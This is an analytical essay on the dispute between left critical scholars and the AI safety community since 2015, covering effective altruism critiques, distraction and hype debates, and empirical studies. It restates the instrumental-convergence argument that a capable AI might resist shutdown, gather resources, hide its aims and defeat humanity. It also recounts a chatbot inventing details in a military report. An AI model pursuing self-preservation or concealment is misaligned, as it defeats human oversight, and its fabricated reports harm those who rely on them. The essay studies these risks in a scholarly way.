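# How left critical scholars and the AI safety community have read each other since 2015

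## Who are the two groups, and how did they first meet?

Since about 2015, two groups have warned about artificial intelligence (AI) from very different starting points and have written, often sharply, about each other. The AI safety community consists of researchers, funders and campaigners who work to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophe, including the loss of human control. Left critical scholars draw on Marxism, critical theory (including its feminist, anti-racist and decolonial branches) and science and technology studies (STS), which examines how institutions, interests and cultures shape science and technology and are shaped by them. Safety researchers mostly ask what will happen when machines surpass the people who built them, while left scholars mostly ask who owns the machines, who works under them and who gains.

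Neither group is uniform, and many people who argue about AI belong to neither. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing factions and rejects the idea that there are only two sides. That seems fair for the public debate as a whole. The quarrel between safety researchers and left scholars is one part of that debate and has its own founding texts.

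### The AI safety community

Two writers supplied most of the AI safety community's early ideas. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) traces the field's intellectual roots to how they presented general AI as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Many of the arguments took shape on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky started in 2009, and the circle around it is known as the rationalist community. Money and recruits came largely from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Its membership overlapped with the AI safety community's from the start. For example, Toby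 Ord worked at Bostrom's institute and founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity.

The AI safety community was small for years. It now includes teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue its intended goals or values. Britain opened an AI Safety Institute in late 2023, and the United States soon did the same. Mass campaigns have also formed, and the largest has gathered more than 134,000 signatures for a ban on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Bo and colleagues add that the research has widened to include governance and the engineering of whole systems. They describe this as a response to critics who found the field too closed and too focused on technology, but they do not test that causal claim.

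### The extinction argument

What holds these people together is an argument, or at least a family of arguments, that advanced AI could end in human extinction. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, gives a compact version. He is a Swedish mathematician who places his own work mostly on the safety side. With the two theses behind his premise about motives written out separately, it runs like this:

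1. People can in principle build a machine that vastly exceeds them in the mental abilities needed to take over the world.
2. They may do so in the not too distant future.
3. Intelligence does not settle goals. Almost any final goal can go with almost any level of intelligence (the orthogonality thesis).
4. Almost any final goal gives a capable system reason to seek the same intermediate things: to stay switched on, to acquire resources, to keep its goal unchanged, and to hide its aims while it is still weak (the instrumental convergence thesis).
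5. So unless its makers first learn to give such a machine goals that put human welfare first, it may well end up in conflict with humanity, and win.

Häggström bases the first step on evolution, which produced human brains by a crude local search and is unlikely to have found the best possible design. The second step is a forecast. In 2020 the most careful estimate, by Ajeya Cotra, put the median date three decades away; by 2024, he reports, many estimates had fallen below ten years. The argument doesn't require malice or robot bodies, since a system that can only produce text could still act through the people it persuades.

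The third step has drawn the most criticism from philosophers. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2021 that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out that killing people to make more paperclips is wrong. Häggström answers that they conflate facts and values, since a machine could know what humans think is wrong and have no reason to care. His reply succeeds only if it is possible to grasp a moral truth without being moved to act on it, which philosophers have long disputed. He concedes that the framework is not a theorem and claims only that it has survived more than a decade of scrutiny. Step five relies on treating the machine's makers as a single party that cares about human welfare, and many left critics start by objecting to that assumption.

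### Left scholars and AI ethicists

Marxist writers on AI look first at capital and labour. They study how firms use software to replace workers or set their pace, as in Amazon's warehouses, and where the resulting profit goes. Scholars in science and technology studies (STS) look first at institutions and knowledge, and study how laboratories, funders and benchmarks settle what counts as a good result. Critical theorists look first at domination and ideology, the ideas that make an unequal order seem natural or inevitable. Feminist, anti-racist and decolonial scholars have extended that inquiry to the categories machines use to sort people. These traditions overlap in practice. Dan McQuillan's *Resisting AI* (2022), for example, draws on several of them to conclude that the whole project of AI is tainted and that sabotage is a legitimate response.

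AI ethics is a separate academic field centred on fairness, accountability and present social harm. Häggström lists its usual topics as bias, deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property and the energy that models consume. Some, but not all, of its practitioners are on the left. Outsiders easily confuse all these labels. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson admitted in 2022, after joining OpenAI to work on safety, that a few months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were near synonyms.

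*Tracing Class and Capitalism in Critical AI Research*, an article by Ericson, Dobbe and Lindgren in the journal tripleC, measures part of the difference between AI ethics and left scholarship by counting publications. The three researchers searched the Scopus index on 22 June 2023 for publications that paired an AI term with a word such as "feminis\*", "decolonial", "marx\*" or "capitalis\*", or that used the phrase "critical AI studies". They got 1,212 hits. Ericson then did most of the sifting by hand, which left 380 articles (the paper also gives the figure as 389). The team could download 309 of these and dropped nine that were mainly in languages other than English, leaving 300 texts with about 2.6 million words.

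They next used a program to turn each article into a list of 300 numbers, so that articles with similar vocabulary got similar lists, and sorted the articles into six clusters. Two clusters, totalling 95 articles, centred on capital, labour, power and surveillance. Another looked to them like mainstream AI ethics, which had entered the sample mostly through the topic of gender. Finally, they counted the words used in the articles.

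| Term | Average uses per article, 95 articles on capital, labour and surveillance | Average uses per article, the rest |
|---|---|---|
| capitalism, capitalist | 16.05 | 3.71 |
| Marx, Marxist | 5.73 | 1.89 |
| class | 1.22 | 0.72 |
| colonial and related words | 8.25 | 2.52 |
| gender | 5.60 | 12.69 |
| bias | 3.14 | 14.26 |
| fairness | 1.19 | 6.01 |

Some of this pattern comes from the method. As Ericson and colleagues acknowledge, a program that groups texts by vocabulary will produce groups with different vocabularies. A search that includes "capitalis\*" also cannot be used to measure how common talk of capitalism is in general. The size of the gaps is more informative. "Bias" is more than four times as frequent outside the two clusters as inside them, and "fairness" five times. In a rougher check of 49,254 AI publications in the social sciences and humanities, 330, or about 0.7 per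 cent, mention Marx or capitalism in the title, abstract or keywords, though many of the 49,254 only use AI as a tool.

Ericson and colleagues conclude that feminist perspectives, and to some extent anti-racist ones, have entered critical AI research at large, while the analysis of class and capitalism remains confined to an enclave, which they regret. An ethicist who objects to the AI safety community's talk of extinction is therefore probably not speaking as a Marxist, and may not share a Marxist's reasons.

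### The meeting of 2015

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the extinction argument to a general readership in 2014. The following January the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit then less than a year old, gathered AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers in San Juan for a conference closed to the press. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists all three founders of DeepMind among the scientific organisers. Bostrom, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk appeared together in a session on whether an "intelligence explosion" was science or fiction, with Yudkowsky on the panel. Another three-hour session covered the economic effects of AI.

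An open letter followed on 11 January. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reports that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by that day. The total has since passed 11,000. Musk gave $10 million for research that month. The letter itself, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), calls in mild terms for more work on making AI "robust and beneficial" and never mentions extinction. This helps to explain why Yann LeCun, later a prominent sceptic of AI doom, signed it alongside Yudkowsky.

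The substance is in an attached list of research topics, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) published under the same title. Their long-term items concern machines that surpass people at most mental tasks. Their short-term items are closer to what left critics would later accuse the field of ignoring. They write that automation may widen inequality and that the disparity "may fall disproportionately along lines of race, class, and gender". They propose studies of basic income, minimum wages and tax, and they ask whether autonomous weapons would become the tool of choice for oppressors. So safety people were already thinking about social harm in 2015. But they treat the economic harms as economists might, as side effects of growth to be corrected. The heading is "Optimizing AI's Economic Impact", the policies are for "managing adverse effects", and none of the economic questions is about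 who should own the systems.

Amia Srinivasan, an Oxford philosopher, complained of a similar omission in September. Her essay *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, published in the London Review of Books, reviewed *Doing Good Better* by William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism. Only a couple of paragraphs in the essay deal with AI, but it shaped how many on the left would read the safety community, because it treated concern about AI as a product of effective altruism's way of thinking.

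Srinivasan begins with MacAskill's method. He measures good roughly in quality-adjusted life-years, each equal to one year in full health, and asks what difference one extra person or pound makes compared with what would have happened anyway. He estimates that a doctor in a poor country might save the equivalent of 300 lives over a career, while a financier who gives $50,000 a year for 40 years to a charity that supplies malaria nets, at $3,400 per life saved, could save about 580. Srinivasan accepts that such sums can guide a donation, and she set up a donation herself halfway through reading the book. But she objects that the sums stop working as problems become political. "What's the expected marginal value of becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary?" she asks. Any answer would require assigning a value and a probability to a world nobody can describe. Altruists who rely on these sums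 will therefore tend towards problems they can quantify and neglect what she holds responsible for mass poverty, including debt, imperialism and the exploitation of labour.

Srinivasan's example of the opposite failure is existential risk, where the figures are so loose that they can be used to justify anything. Bostrom had estimated that 10⁵² people might live in the future if humanity spreads through space and learns to run minds on computers. Suppose that number has a 1 per cent chance of being right, and a donation cuts the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. The expected gain is 10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰, or 10³⁰ lives. (Srinivasan gives this as a hundred billion times the value of saving a billion people. The product is larger than that, which strengthens her argument.) Compared with that number, no living person counts for much. She finds it unsurprising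 that a doctrine with this result is popular in Silicon Valley, where it implies that people's own work is of supreme humanitarian importance.

This objection is strong against Bostrom's arithmetic but weak against the five steps above. Russell and colleagues had already declined to argue from tiny probabilities. They wrote that research on control is worth a modest sum if the chance of building such machines is merely "non-negligible", just as home insurance is worth buying though few houses burn down. Srinivasan does not discuss whether a superintelligent machine is possible or whether people could control one. She asks why a certain class of people finds the idea so appealing, and even an accurate answer would not change the size of the risk.

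### The replies

Effective altruists took the essay seriously. The post that opened the *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better* on their forum called it some of the most thoughtful outside criticism in some time, and noted that Srinivasan had talked at length with MacAskill before publishing. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, the careers charity MacAskill set up, had already published their standard answer in July, in a piece titled "Effective Altruists Love Systemic Change".

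Scott Alexander, whose blog Slate Star Codex was prominent in the rationalist community, objected to Srinivasan's argument in *Beware Systemic Change* (22 September 2015). He separated causes that pit "man versus nature" from those that pit "man versus man". Nobody favours malaria, but many people favour capitalism, and when two sides each raise $10 million to fight over an election, they spend $20 million and change nothing. Srinivasan had mentioned that Friedrich Engels worked at a Manchester mill to support Marx, as proof that one can earn money for radical causes. A character in a dialogue in Alexander's post treats Engels as a warning, because he was a very effective donor whose gift ended in mass murder. The example is selective, since the abolition of slavery was also a fight of man against man, and Alexander later added a note that he was no longer sure of this half of the post. He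 also put AI risk among the causes that nobody minds others working on, which no longer holds, since a campaign to prohibit superintelligence sets its supporters against the companies trying to build it.

Two years later, Berkey (2017) gave the fullest philosophical answer in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*. He argues that the critics face a dilemma. Effective altruists are committed to whatever the evidence suggests will do the most good. If the evidence favors institutional reform, or even revolution, they ought to back it, and the critics have no objection to their principles. If it doesn't, the critics need a reason to prefer institutional change anyway, and Berkey finds no plausible one. He stresses that his argument leaves open whether effective altruists should spend most of their time and money on reforming institutions.

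In a note, Berkey extends the point to existential risk. Efforts to prevent extinction have a low chance of success but would do enormous good if they worked, and the same is true of efforts to overthrow global capitalism. Someone who thinks overthrowing capitalism is worth a lifetime's work therefore needs a principled reason to dismiss preventing extinction as fantasy. Berkey recognizes that the argument also applies to altruists who fund AI work with a low chance of success, who should not reject political projects just because they are unlikely to succeed.

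His reply is sound, but Srinivasan had already conceded most of it. She says there is "no principled reason" why effective altruists should side with benevolent capitalism, and that their principles might support revolution. She attacks the movement as it was in 2015, with its habits of measurement and its donors. It matters little that the movement's principles would permit revolution if the tools used to apply them can never recommend it.

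Later critics took up that line of argument. Broi (2019), in *Effective altruism and systemic change*, argues against targeting the core principles and instead criticises working assumptions such as diminishing returns, the idea that each extra pound spent on a cause does less good than the one before. That assumption would count against political campaigns, which may achieve nothing until they are large enough to win. The American philosopher Alice Crary (2024) makes a related charge, that effective altruists dismiss justice movements as ineffective without having the means to judge them. Outside the academy, the objection remained blunter. *Defective Altruism* (2022), in the socialist magazine Current Affairs, told readers that socialism was the most effective altruism and that they needed nothing else.

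### Turning points, 2014 to 2026

- July 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- January 2015: The Future of Life Institute holds its Puerto Rico conference and releases its open letter.
- September 2015: Srinivasan's essay appears in the London Review of Books, and Alexander answers it.
- August 2017: Berkey publishes his defence of effective altruism online.
- 2021: Lee Vinsel, an STS scholar, coins "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts and spreads a technology's exaggerated claims.
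- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT; FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind much effective altruist money, collapses.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.
- May 2023: Leading researchers and company heads sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit.
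- April 2024: Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres publish their paper on "TESCREAL", an acronym for seven movements that they say drive the pursuit of general AI.
- January 2025: Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe "gradual disempowerment", the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state.
- Autumn 2025: The Future of Life Institute launches its call to prohibit superintelligence.
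- March 2026: A broad coalition issues the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which warns of power concentrated in unaccountable institutions.
- September 2026: Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduce a bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligence.

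## Does talk of extinction distract from the harms AI does now?

Srinivasan objected to how effective altruists reason. Other critics object to the consequences. They say that talk of extinction takes something away from the people whom AI already harms, but differ on whether that is public attention, money or the effort of legislators. Each claim needs its own test because these are not scarce in the same way. A newspaper reader can easily worry about two dangers, but a foundation cannot spend the same grant twice, and a parliament has only so many days in a session. Critics would also have to show that present harms would have got more attention, money or effort without the talk of extinction, not just that extinction gets a great deal.

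### From Crawford to the pause letter

Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher who studies AI's social effects, wrote in her 2016 New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem* that warnings from Musk and Bostrom had "attracted millions of dollars and spawned a multitude of conferences". She called this hand-wringing a distraction from real problems, above all the sexism and racism in software that sorts people and chooses which advertisements they see. That October, Crawford and Calo (2016) argued in Nature that fears about the future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. The irritation extended beyond the left. Baum (2016), who studies global catastrophes, noted that many people in AI had received the focus on superintelligence poorly.

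The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published in March 2023, became the critics' best-known target. It asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree quickly. More than 31,000 people have signed it. The letter is broader than its reputation suggests. It warns of "loss of control of our civilization", but it also asks whether machines should flood the public with propaganda and automate away fulfilling jobs, and it calls for watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm. Its notes cite "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of ever larger language models.

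Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote that paper, disowned the letter within days. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, traced the harms of AI to the people and corporations that deploy it. It called longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority now, a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harms. Coldewey's (2023) *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter* listed the harms they had in mind, including worker exploitation, data theft and the concentration of power. In *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

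The two sides were closer on policy than their language suggests. The four authors said they agreed with a number of the letter's recommendations and had themselves proposed watermarking in 2021. They complained, as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the good proposals. They also wanted a duty on companies to disclose their training data and rules against exploitative labour practices, neither of which is in the letter.

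The Future of Life Institute responded to the same complaint in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). To the question of whether the letter meant it wasn't concerned about present harms, it answered "Absolutely not." It called present and future harms "not mutually exclusive challenges", and it had backed the European Union's AI Act and American action against misleading claims about AI. This answers a charge of indifference but not the charge of distraction, since an organisation can care about both kinds of harm and still find that its most prominent statement draws attention away from the rest of its work. However, the quarrel also brought the four authors coverage from TechCrunch, Reuters and Fox Business in a week when they might otherwise have had none.

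### The argument from urgency

Two months later, researchers and company heads signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made the charge more carefully. They allow that a future system might wipe out humanity, but argue that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. If the signatories believe existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres at once. The company heads have not done this, so most signatories presumably think runaway AI is some way off and depends on a scientific advance nobody can foresee. In that case, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argue, the harms AI does now, which people can reduce now, should come first.

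The inference from the companies' behaviour is weak. A company head might fear the technology and keep going because a rival would carry on regardless, the explanation the Future of Life Institute gives in its answers about the pause. The last step also has a gap, because a problem's urgency depends on when work on it has to start, which can be long before the harm arrives. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell had made a similar point in 2016 against the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who cited surveys showing that few experts expected superintelligence soon. They replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it was near. Forecasts have since shortened, as Häggström reported.

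Lazar and colleagues make a better argument when they ask why anyone would trust us to handle future AI if we won't do the hard work on the AI we have. Regulators and courts learn by practice, so even a person who cares only about extinction has a reason to start with present harms. But this doesn't show that worrying about extinction hinders work on present harms.

Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, think that talk of extinction must distract from present harms. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, they accept that work on near and distant risks could in theory inform each other. But they say cooperation breaks down because longtermists rely on the kind of arithmetic that Srinivasan attacked, in which no present injustice can outweigh the future lives at stake and a right such as human dignity is not counted.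 The two outlooks conflict, they write, because "one framework is designed to override the other." Like Srinivasan's objection, this applies only to people who reason from Bostrom's sums. Someone who sees a serious chance of losing control of AI within a few decades has enough reason to work on that risk for the sake of the eight billion people now alive.

Most of these critics come from AI ethics or from campaigns for digital rights. Writers in the socialist press have debated the same charge more recently, and they agree less. In September 2026, Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* that insiders' warnings of extinction are a way of selling AI, and the magazine added in its summary that the fantasy distracts from real damage. Leigh Phillips replied a day later, in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, that the left must not ignore the dangers.

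A week later, Branko Marcetic took a third position in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026). He writes that the debate over rogue agents and superintelligence is in many ways beside the point, though he does not tell readers to stop worrying about them. In his main example, taken from a CNN report, an American special operations analyst used a chatbot in the spring of 2026 to help write a report on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot invented components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to board the ship, and planes had already taken off when officials looked into the report and called the operation off. Marcetic also argues that misplaced trust in Maven, Palantir's AI targeting tool, contributed to a strike that killed scores of Iranian schoolgirls. He writes that commanders' staff had cut hours of work to minutes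 and assumed that the tool would catch any errors. His argument does not depend on the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

### Public attention

The claim about attention is the easiest to test. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists in Zurich, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in all. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Three groups each read five headlines with short lead texts, which covered only existential threats, only immediate harms or only benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone.

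Participants then rated AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. If extinction headlines distract from immediate harms, people who read them should rate those harms lower. The table shows the estimated effect of the extinction headlines. The values in the last column are corrected for the number of hypotheses tested, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

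| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
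| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven estimates for immediate harm has the sign the critics predict. In Study 2, readers of extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just misses significance after correction. The drop did not appear again in the larger Study 3. But Study 3 used an entirely American sample and had participants rate every statement, whereas those in Study 2 rated one of each kind, so I would not treat the question as closed. Still, the overall pattern goes against the critics' charge. People in every group in Study 3 also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely.

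*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, took the result to mean that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That conclusion is too strong. Participants read five headlines and answered a survey, whereas the critics have years of news coverage in mind. The rating scales also let people report worry about every risk at once. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants to rank the risks, which forces a choice, and in Study 2 they asked about support for AI policies. Both measures come closer to what the critics mean, but the article's main text reports neither. Crawford and Calo were also complaining about researchers, and an experiment on the public cannot show how researchers or editors divide their time. Hoes made a more modest claim in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the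 expense of present problems.

Some campaigners now think that extinction is a poor way to hold the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises when the subject is lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. They say that campaigns built on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation. If they are right, talk of extinction holds the public's attention less than its critics suppose.

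### Money and law

There is little evidence on whether funding for AI safety takes money from work on present harms. Müller and Spielkamp report that Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to effective altruism, had directed $336 million to AI safety research, a figure that comes from a 2023 post on LessWrong. They give no comparable figure for work on discrimination or labour. Even a large gap would not show what the funder would otherwise have done with the money. Given its ties to effective altruism, it might well have spent the money on malaria or animal welfare, in which case researchers on algorithmic bias lost nothing. Public money is a better place to look for a trade-off, because a ministry with a fixed research budget has to choose what to fund. Müller and Spielkamp mention one candidate, the British government's Alignment Project, but do not say what it displaced.

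*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) sets out the complaints each camp makes about the other. One is that firms penalised employees who raised social harms and later funded the safety community's concerns. Some safety researchers reply that there is no imbalance of resources, and the two camps disagree about how far money for one means less for the other.

The claim about legislation is supported by an anecdote but hasn't been tested. In 2022 an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a staff member with the US senator Martin Heinrich, who then became one of four senators leading the Senate's "insight forums" on AI in 2023 and 2024. Müller and Spielkamp present this as a direct channel of influence. It shows access, but not that a bill on discrimination failed because of it. Kak and Myers West, who direct the AI Now Institute, which Crawford co-founded, called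 the same forums a stalling tactic. But they blamed a "closed door industry-dominated process" for diverting the momentum to regulate, which is a complaint about lobbying rather than about talk of extinction. In Britain, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

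Recent laws show no clear trade-off between addressing AI's current harms and guarding against catastrophe. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 restricts the use of AI in hiring, policing and credit scoring, and also requires the makers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce systemic risks. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic harm from the largest models and signed several laws against deepfakes. A year later he signed a narrower law on catastrophic risk and another on companion chatbots, but vetoed a bill to limit how far employers could let software discipline or dismiss workers. Believers in a trade-off could cite that last veto and sceptics could cite his 2024 decisions, but neither shows what legislators would have done if nobody had raised extinction. Some groups have also lobbied on both, as when the Future of Life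 Institute joined the youth group Encode Justice in October 2023 to ask for American policies against current and future harms.

### Attempts to dissolve the opposition

Several philosophers and policy researchers have argued that concern about extinction and concern about present harms were never really opposed. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) urge each camp to use the other's work. They argue that people worried about the distant future should care about today's policies and research directions, because these will shape it, and that people working on bias or privacy could use the other camp's forecasting. *Bridging the gap* borrows from law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which parties agree on a particular measure while still disagreeing about the reasons for it. The watermarking proposal of 2023 would have been a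 good candidate for such an agreement.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, go further and take the two labels apart. They find four separate questions behind them:

- Capabilities: does the work concern current AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: does it look at immediate effects on society or at effects much further off?
- Certainty: are the problems well understood or speculative?
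- Extremity: does it deal with harms of every size or mainly with the largest?

Each of these questions is a matter of degree, and the answer to one doesn't determine the answers to the others. A biased algorithm in use today, for example, is a near-term system that could have a long-term impact by entrenching an inequality for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone think that researchers had neglected such cases because they fitted neither camp. They also accept that some of the conflict is about more than terminology, and suggest that the tension between working on what is certain and working on what is extreme may be a central cause of the divide. Moral differences matter too, since someone who gives priority to the worst-off will probably choose to work on social justice regardless of the forecasts.

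Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, challenges the assumption that only one kind of harm can be existential. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had said in 2023 that Gebru's concerns were not "existentially serious" in the way his own were. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, replies with two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions reinforce one another and weaken the systems that society depends on, until a shock that a healthy society would absorb causes an irreversible collapse. These disruptions are the familiar subjects of AI ethics, including manipulation, misinformation, surveillance and lost jobs.

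The Chinese ship incident fits this second picture rather well. CNN attributed the near-miss to young analysts who trust chatbots too much and to the Pentagon's haste in adopting them. Those are slow changes, and the false report could have triggered a war between two nuclear powers without any superintelligence being involved.

If Kasirzadeh is right, some work on present harms is also work to prevent extinction, and the charge of distraction is much weaker. But critics on the left may object to valuing that work on this basis. Her hypothesis covers only "critically significant" social risks, those that wear down a society's ability to recover. When police arrest the wrong man because of a faulty face match, the injustice is complete whether or not it weakens civilisation, yet a programme that ranked harms by their contribution to collapse might put his case near the bottom. Kasirzadeh also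 does not specify where the critical thresholds lie, so it is hard to tell which present harms could contribute to catastrophe or how close any society is to it.

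## Is the fear of dangerous AI a form of hype?

Critics who call AI risk a distraction can accept that advanced AI might one day be dangerous. Harsher critics regard the danger itself as marketing. They usually make three claims together: AI systems cannot do what people say they can, warnings of catastrophe help the companies that sell the systems, and a model's "goals" describe its behaviour but do not cause it. Each claim could be true without the others. A company can profit from an accurate warning, and a program without goals could still be very capable.

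### From parrots to criti-hype

Bender, Gebru and colleagues made the best-known case against the systems' abilities in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They were writing about language models such as BERT and GPT-3, which learn to predict words from huge amounts of text. They argued that every language pairs forms with meanings, but the text a model learns from contains only the forms, so the model has no access to meaning and "no actual language understanding is taking place" when it passes a test of comprehension. They cited experiments in which researchers removed accidental clues from the test questions and showed how much the models had relied on them.

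"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also explains why language models' output convinces people. Readers make sense of words by guessing at the beliefs and intentions of whoever wrote them, and they do this even when no person wrote them. The paper therefore describes coherence as "in the eye of the beholder". It uses the term "stochastic parrot" for a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to what they mean.

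Much of the paper is about whose language the models learn, a different problem that arises whether or not they understand anything. GPT-2's training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men and 64 per cent were between 18 and 29. The builders of another data set removed every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, which also removed much of what gay and transgender people had written for each other.

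In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) asked whether the AI products on the market work. They found that scholars acknowledged product failures but had seldom studied them systematically. In the work they reviewed, one researcher had found that many "intelligent" systems in public agencies were simple models built on hand-written rules. Another group had found that policymakers often define AI by its likeness to humans, which may lead them to neglect more mundane failures. Arvind Narayanan's term for the worst products, "snake oil", had already caught on.

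Lee Vinsel defined his term "criti-hype" in 2021 as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw connects it with the writer Cory Doctorow's joke about the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps selling to investors. A critic who accuses Meta of controlling its users' minds disapprovingly repeats the company's own boast about its advertising.

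Vinsel was complaining about his fellow critics. He returned to the theme in a 2024 essay, summarised in NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, where he scolded progressive academics for studying the latest "emerging" technologies instead of those that hurt people now. Others applied his term to the industry. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* introduced Vinsel's idea by remarking that people tell you a technology could ruin us all "when they're selling something". Accusing the industry of shrewd salesmanship is a different charge from Vinsel's, which was that critics were gullible.

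In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at Gebru's institute, DAIR, combined the two lines of attack. They treat AI as an elaborate form of autocomplete and talk of existential risk as part of the con, and they promise to show readers how to fight "Big Tech's hype". In an earlier Scientific American essay, they contrasted the industry's "end-of-days hype" with wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and the wage theft that management software makes easier.

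Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, looked for the hype in the academic literature. On 27 September 2024 they searched two large indexes, Scopus and Web of Science, for articles on AI and existential risk. They got 233 results and kept 81 after removing duplicates and off-topic articles. At least two of them read each article. They wanted to know how the articles defined AI, how they handled probability, and what they assumed about the society in which the catastrophe would happen.

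Many of the articles defined AI by a contest with humans, such as the Turing test or a board game. A considerable share tied the loss of control to consciousness or sentience. In one, the dangerous epoch begins when machines become self-conscious, and in another, AI develops motives once it becomes aware of its "own mortality". Few discussed who owns the infrastructure or how to intervene politically. Bareis and colleagues conclude that regulators should look at how AI is embedded in society now, because any later catastrophe would have to arise from those conditions.

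The finding by Bareis and colleagues is fair to the 81 articles but less fair to the AI safety community. They excluded everything without peer review, even though they note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. The five-step argument that Häggström set out comes from that excluded literature and contains no mention of consciousness. Bareis and colleagues also say that the investor Marc Andreessen's political ties helped move the extinction agenda to the centre of American policy, but he is one of that agenda's loudest opponents.

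### The quarrel of September 2026

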